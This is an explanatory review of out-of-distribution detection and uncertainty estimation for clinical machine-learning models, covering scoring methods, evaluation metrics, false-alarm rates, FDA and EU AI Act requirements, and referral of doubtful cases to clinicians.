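# Can uncertainty estimates make clinical AI safe to deploy? The limits of out-of-distribution detection in medicine

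## How clinical models meet unfamiliar patients and how their doubt is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, a warning or a recommendation about a particular patient. Much of it now uses machine learning. Developers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients, and a hospital applies the model to new ones. The model returns a number for any record in the right format, even if the patient is quite unlike those in its training data, and that number may look normal. One proposed safeguard is a second number that measures how uncertain the prediction is, so that a clinician can take over when the uncertainty is high.

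For example, in *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to estimate the probability that an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They used 21,139 intensive-care stays of at least 48 hours, with a death rate of 13.23%, from MIMIC-III, a database from a single Boston hospital. They took fourteen routine measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose, from the first 48 hours of each stay. They then reduced each series to summary statistics, including its minimum, its mean and how often staff took the measurement, which gave 588 features per stay.

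Ulmer and colleagues then turned to eICU, a database of patient stays at many US hospitals. Testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data is called external validation. The death rate in eICU was almost the same, at 12.53%, but when they plotted both groups of patients in one feature space, the groups hardly overlapped.

### How patients come to differ from the training data

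Patient records in the training data follow a distribution $p(x)$, and records at the hospital using the model follow a distribution $q(x)$. Records are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a $q$ that differs from $p$, and in-distribution if they come from $p$. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs. Some statisticians use the term only when the relation between inputs and outcome, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Ulmer and colleagues drop that condition, which seems sensible for hospitals, since a ward that admits different patients may well treat them differently too.

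Strictly speaking, OOD describes a source of patients rather than a single patient. If a model was trained on patients in Boston, some patients in a Chicago hospital will still have records that could have come from Boston. An OOD detector gives each record a score $s(x)$ for how unfamiliar it is and flags the record if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Because the score is based on that record alone, no detector can perfectly separate the two populations where they overlap.

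A new disease is the most obvious cause of a shift. Models built before the COVID-19 outbreak were not trained on any patients with its combination of symptoms. The problem is less obvious in cancer diagnosis, where some classifiers identify a tumour's type from chemical marks on its DNA. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns that a tumour type missing from the reference data may still receive a high-confidence label.

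Often the diseases stay the same but the hospital changes. A new protocol can alter which patients reach the ward, and Ulmer and colleagues simulated this by leaving either planned or emergency admissions out of the training data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) lists image quality, direction of view and each centre's way of acquiring and preparing images among the factors that shift. A chest X-ray taken from back to front differs in its geometry from one taken from front to back, and a different scanner may give poorer contrast. The patients can also differ. A child's chest X-ray is OOD for a model trained on adults, and so is the X-ray of an adult with an implant if the training images showed none. Ulmer and colleagues also simulated data errors by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, which is roughly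 the effect of a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit.

Several of these causes can occur together. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests a model for chronic kidney disease on MIMIC patients, 23.7% of whom had the disease, compared with 62.5% in the training set. MIMIC does not routinely record seven of the model's 24 inputs, including appetite and urine sugar, so the researchers filled the gaps with typical values from the training set, which held no information about individual MIMIC patients.

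Researchers also sort unfamiliar inputs by how far they lie from the training data. Far-OOD inputs are clearly unlike it, such as a chest film given to an eye model. Near-OOD inputs resemble it, such as cases of a new disease in the same ward. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* includes a typical near-OOD test. Both the familiar and unfamiliar slides show lymph-node tissue, but the familiar diseased slides contain cancer that has spread there and the unfamiliar ones contain a lymphoma. Any prediction on a far-OOD input is meaningless, so rejecting it loses nothing useful. Near-OOD inputs and covariate shifts are harder to judge because the model may still be right about some of them.

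### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Two patients with identical records for 48 hours may have different outcomes, and more records of the same kind would not help a model tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty, which includes uncertainty about unfamiliar patients, comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for instance because the training data included too few similar patients.

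In principle, a clinician who looks at the same recording may do better than the model when the doubt is epistemic, but when it is aleatoric, a second look should not help and the patient needs a new recording or another test. However, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a review of work on heart, brain and muscle recordings, concludes that current methods cannot separate the two in classification. Estimates of one kind rise and fall with estimates of the other, and high aleatoric uncertainty can hide the epistemic part. The boundary also depends on the developer's choices, because a model with fewer inputs has less to learn and more that it can never predict.

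### The main scores

A classifier already gives a probability for each possible outcome, and the cheapest score is the largest of them:

$$\max_c \; p(y=c \mid x)$$

A low maximum softmax probability, the probability a model gives its most likely class, signals doubt. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* for finding both misclassified and OOD inputs, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection". In a model with only two outcomes, the score just restates the predicted risk. A patient with a 2% risk of death scores 0.98, one with a 13% risk scores 0.87, and one with a 50% risk gets the lowest possible score, 0.5. The score does not measure how close a patient's record is to the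 training data, and a network can give probabilities near 1 to records far from any it was trained on.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the outcomes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome gets all the probability and highest when every outcome gets the same share. With logarithms to base 2, a death risk of 50% has an entropy of 1, a risk of 13% about 0.56 and a risk of 2% about 0.14. For two outcomes, entropy ranks patients by uncertainty in the same order as the highest class probability does. It adds information only when there are three or more possible diagnoses, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the less likely ones.

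Disagreement requires several predictions for the same patient. In an ensemble, developers train a handful of networks separately on the same data. In Monte Carlo dropout they keep one network, switch off a random part of its units, record the prediction, and repeat this perhaps 50 times. With $K$ predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ of the risk and their mean $\bar p$, the simplest measure is the standard deviation:

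$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2}$$

Mutual information compares the entropy of the mean with the mean of the entropies:

$$I \approx H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Suppose three networks all estimate a patient's risk at 50%. The mean is 50%, the entropy of the mean is 1, and both disagreement scores, $\sigma$ and $I$, are zero because the networks agree. If their estimates are instead 10%, 50% and 90%, the mean and its entropy are unchanged, but $\sigma$ is 0.33 and $I$ is 0.35. This is why researchers read disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, subject to the caveat about separability above.

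Distance in feature space looks inside the network. Before its final layer, a network has turned the record into a vector of internal features $z$. The detector stores the mean $\mu_c$ of these vectors for each outcome $c$ in the training data, along with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures how far the new patient lies from the nearest mean:

$$D(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)}$$

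This is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes it sensitive to unusual combinations of values. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* points out that a new case may be unusual only in how its variables go together. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 1.6. A patient who is 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of about 4.7, although neither value is unusual alone.

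A density model leaves the classifier out of it altogether. Developers fit a distribution $\hat p(x)$ to the training records and flag a patient whose record it makes improbable:

$$s(x) = -\log \hat p(x)$$

Ulmer and colleagues used a simple Gaussian model of this type and an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record to a few numbers and rebuilds it as $\hat x$. The rebuilding error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ tends to be larger for records unlike those in training. The other scores in this list come from the predictive model's own outputs or internal features. Developers call a detector post-hoc if they can compute its score without retraining that model. Any of these scores can also be used in conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate.

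### How to judge a score

The usual yardstick is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 ranks the cases backwards. What it measures depends on which cases count as positive. Here are five invented patients, each with a doubt score:

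| Patient | Doubt score | Source | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | other hospital | right |
| B | 0.6 | training hospital | wrong |
| C | 0.4 | other hospital | right |
| D | 0.3 | training hospital | wrong |
| E | 0.2 | training hospital | right |

When the score is tested as an OOD detector, the patients from the other hospital, A and C, count as positive. Pairing each of them with B, D and E gives six pairs. A outranks all three and C outranks D and E, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Failure detection means using the score to separate wrong predictions from right ones without knowing the outcome. The positives are now B and D, whose predictions were wrong. B outranks C and E, and D outranks only E, so the AUROC is 3/6, or 0.50. The score is therefore decent at detecting patients from the other hospital but no better than chance at finding errors.

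FPR@95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class, so its meaning also depends on which class is treated as positive. If unfamiliar patients are positive, a value of 0.60 means that a detector catching 95% of them also flags 60% of familiar patients, which would create many false alarms on a ward. If familiar patients are positive, the same value means that the detector accepts 95% of them but also accepts 60% of unfamiliar patients, and so misses most of the patients it was installed to find.

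In selective prediction, also called abstention or deferral, the software withholds its answer on doubtful cases and leaves them to the clinician. The answer rate is the share of cases it still answers. If it withholds A and B, the answer rate falls from 100% to 60%, and the error rate among answered cases falls from two in five to one in three. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend averaging this error rate over all thresholds when comparing methods. They recommend this because some methods alter the classifier itself, and a method that makes the classifier worse can get a higher AUROC for failure detection by adding easily spotted errors.

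A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the outcome. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed rates across bins of predictions, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. The kidney model had an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 patients from its original data, but its best external result was an AUROC of 0.579 with a calibration error of 0.680. The researchers name the change in prevalence as the most direct cause. But prevalence fell by only about 39 percentage points, from 62.5% to 23.7%, so the missing inputs and overfitting to an easy data set probably explain much of the remaining calibration error.

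### Unfamiliar, wrong and miscalibrated

Papers on clinical AI often confuse three questions: whether a patient is unfamiliar, whether a prediction is wrong, and whether a probability is calibrated. Suppose a hospital elsewhere measures blood pressure far more often than the Boston hospital did. One of its patients is comatose, with falling pressure and acidic blood. The number of measurements alone puts her record well outside the training data, but the Boston model correctly gives her a high risk of death, and she dies. Now suppose a man in Boston has unremarkable readings after planned surgery and a predicted risk of 3%, and dies of a sudden clot. The prediction was wrong even though the model was trained on many patients like him. The 3% may still have been calibrated, since about three in every hundred patients given that risk would be expected to die.

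In real data too, how different patients look from the training data can be a poor guide to how well a model performs on them. Ulmer and colleagues found that mortality prediction carried over well from one database to the other between the Boston and eICU data, even though the two sets of patients had almost no overlap in feature space. When they left emergency admissions out of training on the Boston data, the uncertainty scores detected that group barely better than chance. Yet the AUROC for predicting death was only 0.71 to 0.74 in the group, against roughly 0.85 for most of the neural networks on the general test set.

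Jaeger and colleagues see a flaw in how the field tests its methods. Many papers on OOD detection say they aim to catch a classifier's errors, but then score the method against an "outlier" label that has nothing to do with whether the classifier erred. A method scored this way gains credit for passing a familiar case that the classifier gets wrong and loses credit for passing an unfamiliar case that the classifier gets right. The choice of label also affects how methods are designed. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did less well at detecting failures. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tabular data, therefore separates harmful shifts, where accuracy drops, from benign ones, where it holds or improves, and designs its alarm to detect the harmful ones.

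Calibration is a separate property of groups of predictions, so no single patient can confirm or refute it. A model that gave every Boston patient a 13% risk would be almost perfectly calibrated there but have an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every risk a good model produces would ruin its calibration without changing how it ranks patients. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026) notes that calibration often degrades in a new setting even when accuracy holds, so a hospital that checks only accuracy after installing a model could miss the change.

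## What clinicians and regulators need from an uncertainty estimate

A hospital cannot test directly for trust in a clinical AI model. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) replaces trust with three promises from the developer: the model's stated probabilities will match how often the predicted outcomes occur, it will perform consistently across patient groups, and its uncertainty will rise when patients stop resembling the training data. The developer supplies the evidence, and the hospital's governance staff and clinical safety officer verify it every year and whenever the model or the patient population changes. If the model fails to meet a promise, they can ask for recalibration or retraining, or suspend its use.

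Kelly concedes that many of the metrics have no accepted threshold, and proposes recording their values at deployment and treating any material change from that baseline as a breach. This seems reasonable for calibration, though the hospital can't check it until outcomes are known. It is weaker for uncertainty, because a network can assign high confidence to unfamiliar records. Its average entropy could therefore stay flat while the patients change and errors increase.

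### What would help a clinician

A doctor can tell little from a model's overall accuracy about whether its prediction for a particular patient is right. Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare*, argue that users need to know both the general accuracy and the confidence in each prediction. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, want medical models to be able to output "I don't know", and note that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 could not.

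Kompa and colleagues illustrate the idea with two heart patients. They drew 1,000 random resamples of a heart-disease data set, fitted a simple risk model to each, and measured how much each patient's risk estimates varied. The first patient had an estimated risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the second had an estimated risk of 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3 percentage points. They would collect more information on the second patient before making a decision.

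The highest class probability, however, is 0.55 for the first patient and 0.65 for the second, so it ranks the first as more uncertain. Both scores work as intended. The spread is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, whereas the doubt in a risk of 55% may be purely aleatoric. A doctor who sees only the word "uncertain" cannot tell which kind she is dealing with.

So a flag needs a reason, mainly because different reasons call for different responses:

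| Reason for the doubt | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | A blood pressure ten times too high | Correct the value and run the model again |
| Unfamiliar patient | Organs in mirrored positions | Set the prediction aside and judge without it |
| Close call | A complete, ordinary record with a risk near 50% | Order another test |
| Change across the ward | A new scanner | Tell whoever maintains the model |

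Kompa and colleagues expect a model that locates organs in scans to be highly uncertain about a patient whose organs are mirrored. A radiologist who knows that the anatomy caused the uncertainty can confirm the mirroring at a glance, but one who sees only an uncertainty score of 0.7 has to search for the cause.

Current uncertainty scores provide only part of what clinicians and regulators need. A simple range check will catch an impossible blood pressure. It is much harder to tell whether a patient is unlike those in the training data or the case is ambiguous. De Jong and colleagues found that current methods cannot separate these two kinds of uncertainty, called epistemic and aleatoric, in classification.

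Clinicians also need to be able to act on an uncertainty estimate. Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue that developers undervalue actionability, and they propose measuring it before evaluating calibration. Kompa and colleagues suggest that the clinician could request more laboratory values to give the model more information, or an expert could take a second look. Both take time. If a sepsis model flags a patient at 3 a.m. and the only available response is a specialist review later that morning, the flag is not much help.

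Kompa and colleagues see abstention as a way to draw attention to a case, so they would still show clinicians the doubtful prediction. Whether that is wise depends on how clinicians react to a prediction that comes with a warning, which needs to be tested in experiments.

A signal can also work well on average but fail for a particular kind of patient. Suppose it catches 80% of a model's errors in a hospital where one patient in ten belongs to a minority group, and errors are equally common in both groups. It could catch 85% of the errors in the majority but only 35% in the minority, and the hospital might miss the gap if it looked only at the overall figure.

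These proposals come from researchers, and clinicians may rank them differently. The review *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making* calls for formal uncertainty estimates and attributes the slow adoption of medical AI mainly to reluctance to delegate decisions when patient safety is at stake. An uncertainty estimate would ease that reluctance only if clinicians found its warnings usually worth heeding.

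### How many flags would be false alarms

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are unlike the patients in its model's training data. A detector catches 80% of these 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its flags are right, and it misses four patients it should have flagged.

The general rule is short. If a share $\pi$ of patients is unfamiliar, and the detector catches a share $s$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then the share of flags that are right is

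$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here is the same calculation with other rates:

| Unfamiliar patients per 1,000 | Share caught | Share of familiar patients flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 20 | 100% | 10% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 20 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 20 | 80% | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 95% | 60% | 19 | 588 | 3% |
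| 5 | 80% | 10% | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| 100 | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 500 | 80% | 10% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

Catching every unfamiliar patient would barely increase the share of correct flags, because the false flags come from the 980 familiar patients. For half the flags to be correct while the detector still catches 80% of unfamiliar patients, it could wrongly flag at most about 1.6% of familiar ones. The detector in the 60% row, with an FPR@95 of 0.60, would flag more than 600 of the 1,000 patients.

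The detector in the first row is not bad by the usual measure, AUROC. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of unfamiliar patients at a false-positive rate of 10% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. The hospital could raise the threshold until half the flagged patients were unfamiliar, but the detector would then catch only about eight of the 20 unfamiliar patients. To catch 16 with half the flags still correct, it would need an AUROC of about 0.98.

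Whether 14% is good enough depends on the setting. If each check takes ten minutes, the 98 false flags take about 16 hours, or roughly an hour for every unfamiliar patient found. An intensive-care unit might accept that if a missed patient could die, but it would be hard to justify in a routine screening programme.

In the last row, where half the patients are unfamiliar, nearly nine flags in ten are right, but the detector flags 450 of the 1,000 patients. At that point the hospital should probably ask whether to use the model at all.

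Even a correct flag here means only that the patient is unfamiliar. Suppose the model is wrong about 15% of familiar patients and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and that within each group the flags are unrelated to the errors. The model then makes 153 errors in total, and the 114 flagged patients include only about 20 of those errors, or one in eight, because most errors happen to familiar patients. So 17% of flagged patients have a wrong prediction, compared with 15% of all patients, and flagging patients at random would do almost as well.

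### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what a company should submit to sell such software when it uses AI. This kind of guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it marks a recommendation. The FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which may or may not include finalizing this document.

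The FDA asks for information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs, but mostly for readers other than the treating doctor. The information helps the agency's own reviewers interpret the outputs. The FDA also recommends that a company's public summary describe the statistical confidence of the predictions, with any measures of uncertainty, "as applicable".

The agency suggests quantifying uncertainty with repeatability and reproducibility studies. In a repeatability study, the same operator measures the same patient several times with the same device. A reproducibility study varies the operators and devices. Such studies would expose a skin-lesion app whose score jumps when the phone moves slightly. Because they measure only how much results vary, they would miss the error of a model that gives an unfamiliar patient the same wrong risk every time.

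In its draft's sections on labelling, model description, validation and monitoring, the FDA neither asks for an OOD detector nor sets a performance level for one. The nearest thing is an input-quality check in a fictional example, where a device that screens for "Disease X" from a ten-second heart recording shows an error message if the recording fails. The fictional validation study excluded patients with pacemakers, so a clean recording from one of them could presumably pass the check even though the company had not validated the device for such patients.

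The FDA also warns that using such checks to filter out low-quality cases may remove the hard ones, which makes the device look better than it is. The agency describes two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which appears more accurate because its filter is stricter. It recommends reporting how many cases the filter drops and recalculating the results as if the model had got every dropped case wrong. The same danger applies equally to selective prediction.

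In a hypothetical comparison, app A withholds an answer for 100 of 1,000 patients and makes 45 errors on the rest, while app B withholds 20 and makes 69 errors. A is right for 95% of the patients it answers, and B for 93%. If every withheld case counts as an error, A's accuracy falls to 85.5% and B's to 91.1%, so B now scores higher. This worst case is too harsh on software that refers doubtful patients to a clinician, who will be right about many of them. But a fair study of such software still has to count those patients and measure the clinician's accuracy on them.

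The FDA is more specific about labelling. It says companies should report accuracy with confidence intervals, broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. If a device can run at several thresholds, they should report overall and subgroup performance at each one. They should also list known limitations, such as a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. A doctor would want to know this if the model suggested that rare form.

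A label of this kind describes the device in general, and the clinician has to remember it and notice when it applies. A flag would alert her to those cases, but it would also raise false alarms. The FDA says that telling users about a significant risk, including poor performance in some group, "may not be an adequate risk control".

The subgroup figures may also be too imprecise to support firm conclusions. A company that makes no specific claim about a group does not have to test enough of its members to get a statistically reliable result, though the FDA wants "reasonable numbers". In the fictional study, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of 25,000 people, or about 75. If a fifth of them have the disease, as in the whole study, the group's sensitivity of 83.6% is based on about 15 patients, and its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 60% to 95%. Any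 estimate of a detector's performance on unfamiliar patients within that group would be based on even fewer people.

The FDA generally recommends external validation, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that companies test robustness to foreseeable changes in the inputs where the risk justifies it. These tests would reveal a model that fails in a new hospital, but not whether its uncertainty rose when it failed, unless the company measured that too.

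In an FDA example, a disease affects 20% of the people screened, and the device has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. Out of 1,000 people, it correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136, or 0.8 false positives for each true one. An out-of-distribution detector with the same sensitivity and specificity, used on a ward where 2% of patients are unlike those in the training data, would raise about ten false flags for each correct one. A company could therefore report respectable sensitivity and specificity for a detector whose false alarms would deeply frustrate clinicians.

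For software that supports a decision, the FDA may look at how the clinician and the device perform together. In medical imaging, the main evidence is usually a study comparing how readers perform with and without the device. The FDA also warns that tools meant to explain a model's output can "significantly mislead users" if companies do not design and test them well, and it asks companies to validate them. An uncertainty display could similarly mislead doctors, for instance if they read a low uncertainty score as proof that the prediction is right.

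The FDA thinks manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor a device's performance after it goes on sale. Under such a plan, they might track shifts in the input data, changes in patient demographics or disease prevalence, and faults such as missing or duplicate records. The agency adds that these changes do not always raise concerns about harm, which fits the mortality results of Ulmer and colleagues.

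Whether the FDA requires a monitoring plan depends on the device's route to market. It generally does not require one for the 510(k) route, the most relevant here, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For a new type of device, the FDA may require a plan for all devices of that type, and for a device that needs full premarket approval, it may make a plan a condition of approval. Reporting deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions is mandatory on every route, but a wrong prediction may never appear in those reports if nobody traces it back to the software.

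A manufacturer that finds a drop in performance may want to retrain the model. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that a company can submit in advance to avoid needing a new authorisation for each change. Kelly notes that such a plan can name observed drift in the data as a trigger. A detector could therefore alert a manufacturer to drift across the whole patient population, even if its flags on single patients were too unreliable to use on a ward.

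The recommendations above do not apply to all decision support software. US law exempts certain software for health professionals from the definition of a device if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA issued final guidance in January 2026 on which software qualifies. A hospital that wants evidence on uncertainty for exempt software has to ask the vendor for it.

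### Devices that use generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment by October 19 on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is not even draft guidance and sets no current expectations.

The FDA outlines a framework that would rate a device's risk by how independently it acts, from only informing to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. It would then assess devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a first stage of benchmarks on clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and generalisability, and a second stage of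 confirmation under real or realistic clinical conditions, which could be anything from a retrospective test on patient data to a prospective study.

Generative devices pose a particular problem for OOD detection. Mondaq reports that many manufacturers build them on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model, and know little about its training data. A manufacturer that does not know what the model was trained on cannot easily tell which patients differ from its training data, and cannot fit a density model to records it has never seen. The devices also accept open-ended inputs, so the FDA does not think it practical to test every input they might receive.

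Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also acknowledges that some users might not recognise a wrong output and might rely on it. A reliable warning would be most valuable in that situation. But when the FDA asks in the same paper whether it should accept greater uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, it means uncertainty about the device's overall benefits and risks. A device could do well under that arrangement without ever telling a user that a particular answer was doubtful.

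The paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*, with varied advice on how to regulate these devices.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union has set binding requirements in its AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems will have to meet them once those provisions apply, and Kelly matches several of them to the three promises. Article 10 requires providers to use representative data and check it for bias. Article 13 requires instructions that let a hospital interpret the outputs and use the system properly. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare their accuracy metrics. Article 9 covers risk management, and Article 72 covers monitoring after sale.

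Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, and override its output. Warnings about patients for whom the output is uncertain could help them do this, but training and clear instructions might also satisfy the article.

Kelly sees a close fit between the three promises and these rules, which seems fair for the first two. For the promise about shift and uncertainty, Kelly cites Article 15 on robustness and Article 72 on monitoring, which both concern the system as a whole. As Kelly summarises them, neither requires a provider to show a clinician how uncertain a single prediction is, and no duty on Kelly's list requires an OOD detector or sets a detection rate for one. Regulators in Europe and the United States take much the same position on this. They expect companies to know where their models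 fail and to watch for change, but let them decide whether the software should flag individual patients.

### A checklist for the evidence

Uncertainty estimates have no official pass mark, so each hospital has to decide how many misses and false alarms to accept. It can still check whether a study measured the right things.

| Requirement | What a study should show |
|---|---|
| Recognise unfamiliar patients | Real patients from other groups and hospitals score higher than familiar ones, including near-OOD cases |
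| Single out wrong predictions | Wrong predictions get higher doubt scores than right ones, and the error rate falls among the cases the model still answers |
| Raise few false alarms | The number of flags per 1,000 patients and the share that are right, at a realistic rate of unfamiliar patients |
| Give a reason | The flag distinguishes a faulty input, an unfamiliar patient and a close call |
| Lead to an action | The clinician can do something, in the time available, that improves on the model's answer |
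| Work for every group | Detection and false-alarm rates by age, sex, ethnicity, site and equipment |
| Count withheld cases | The answer rate, and results that include the patients left to the clinician |
| Improve decisions | Clinicians decide better with the signal than without it |
| Keep working | The results hold when the hospital repeats the checks on its own patients after installation |

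## The case for models that flag doubtful predictions and defer to clinicians

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* that diagnostic software could refer uncertain cases to clinicians, much as a junior doctor asks a senior colleague about a case she is unsure of. If a model makes most of its mistakes on cases where its uncertainty is high, clinicians can take those cases and leave the rest to the software.

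Deferring doubtful cases to clinicians requires much less of a model than accuracy on every patient. The uncertainty score only has to rank cases so that the errors fall among the most uncertain ones. It doesn't have to identify every unfamiliar patient. Band, Rudner and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) that selective prediction tolerates out-of-distribution cases, because with a good score the model refers the ones it is likely to get wrong. Deferral is also practical for screening, where specialists are scarce and most patients are healthy.

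The argument holds only if the model's errors are concentrated among the cases it flags as doubtful and clinicians do better on those cases than the model would have. Most demonstrations measure the concentration of errors but assume that clinicians do better.

### From a score to a referral

Developers build a selective system on top of a trained model. They take $n$ held-out patients, whose diagnoses they know and whom the model did not see in training, and compute a prediction $\hat y_i$ and an uncertainty score $u_i$ for each. For any threshold $\tau$, the software answers if $u_i \le \tau$ and refers the patient otherwise. The answer rate $A$ and the error rate among answered cases $E$ are then

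$$A(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[u_i\le\tau], \qquad E(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[u_i\le\tau]\;\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\ne y_i]}{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[u_i\le\tau]}$$

Lowering $\tau$ step by step and plotting the error rate $E$ against the answer rate $A$ gives the system's error curve. If the score is useful, $E$ falls as $A$ falls, but if the score is unrelated to the errors, the curve is flat. In that case, using the score to choose which patients to refer is no better than choosing them at random.

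Band and colleagues describe two ways to pick a point on the curve. A clinic that wants at least 95% accuracy can find the smallest share of patients it must refer to reach that level. A clinic whose specialists can see only 20% of patients can read off the accuracy it will get at that referral rate. Either way, the developers fix the threshold $\tau$ and apply it to new patients.

Their own results supply the numbers for a worked example. The task was to find sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that diabetes causes, in photographs of the eye. They trained networks on 35,126 images from EyePACS, a US collection, and tested them on 42,670 others from the same collection. The best single network used Monte Carlo dropout, and its uncertainty score was the entropy of its average prediction. Per 1,000 images, its accuracy figures work out as follows:

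| Answer rate | Accuracy on answered images | Network's errors on answered images | Network's errors on referred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.9% | 91 | 0 |
| 50% | 97.4% | 13 | 78 |
| 30% | 98.1% | 6 | 85 |

When the network answers 50% of the images, the 500 it refers to specialists include 78 of the 91 it would have got wrong. That is an error rate of 15.6%, so referral reduces the total number of errors only if the specialists' rate on those images is lower. If they are wrong about 5% of them, they make 25 errors and the network makes 13 on its half, so the total falls from 91 to 38.

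Referring more patients doesn't always help. Lowering the answer rate to 30% sends specialists another 200 images. The network would make only about seven errors on these, while specialists with the same 5% error rate would make ten. Total errors rise slightly, to 41, and the specialists have 40% more images to read.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of errors remain. Only about 19% of the test images show sight-threatening disease, so a program that labeled every image as free of it would be right about 81% of the time. A clinic would want to know how many of the 13 remaining errors are missed disease, since nobody looks at those eyes again, and whether the errors occur mostly in one group of patients.

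The calculation also assumes that the clinic can refer exactly half its patients. Band and colleagues could rank a whole test set and refer the most doubtful half. A clinic sees patients one at a time and has to set its threshold beforehand. If its patients change, the share it refers changes too, and a service that planned to refer 20% might have to find specialists for 40%.

### Diabetic eye screening

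Leibig and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2017, using the same disease and source of photographs. They applied Monte Carlo dropout and used the spread of the repeated predictions as the uncertainty score. For one image that the network correctly classified as healthy, the average predicted risk of disease was 0.36 and the standard deviation was 0.14. For another, which it wrongly classified as diseased, the average was 0.68 and the standard deviation was 0.27.

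They then sorted 53,576 test images by this spread. When they referred the most uncertain 20%, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they referred 20% at random. The AUROC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.927 on all images to 0.956 after they referred 30%. The AUROC also rose on Messidor, a separate set of 1,200 images not used in training, from 0.955 to 0.978.

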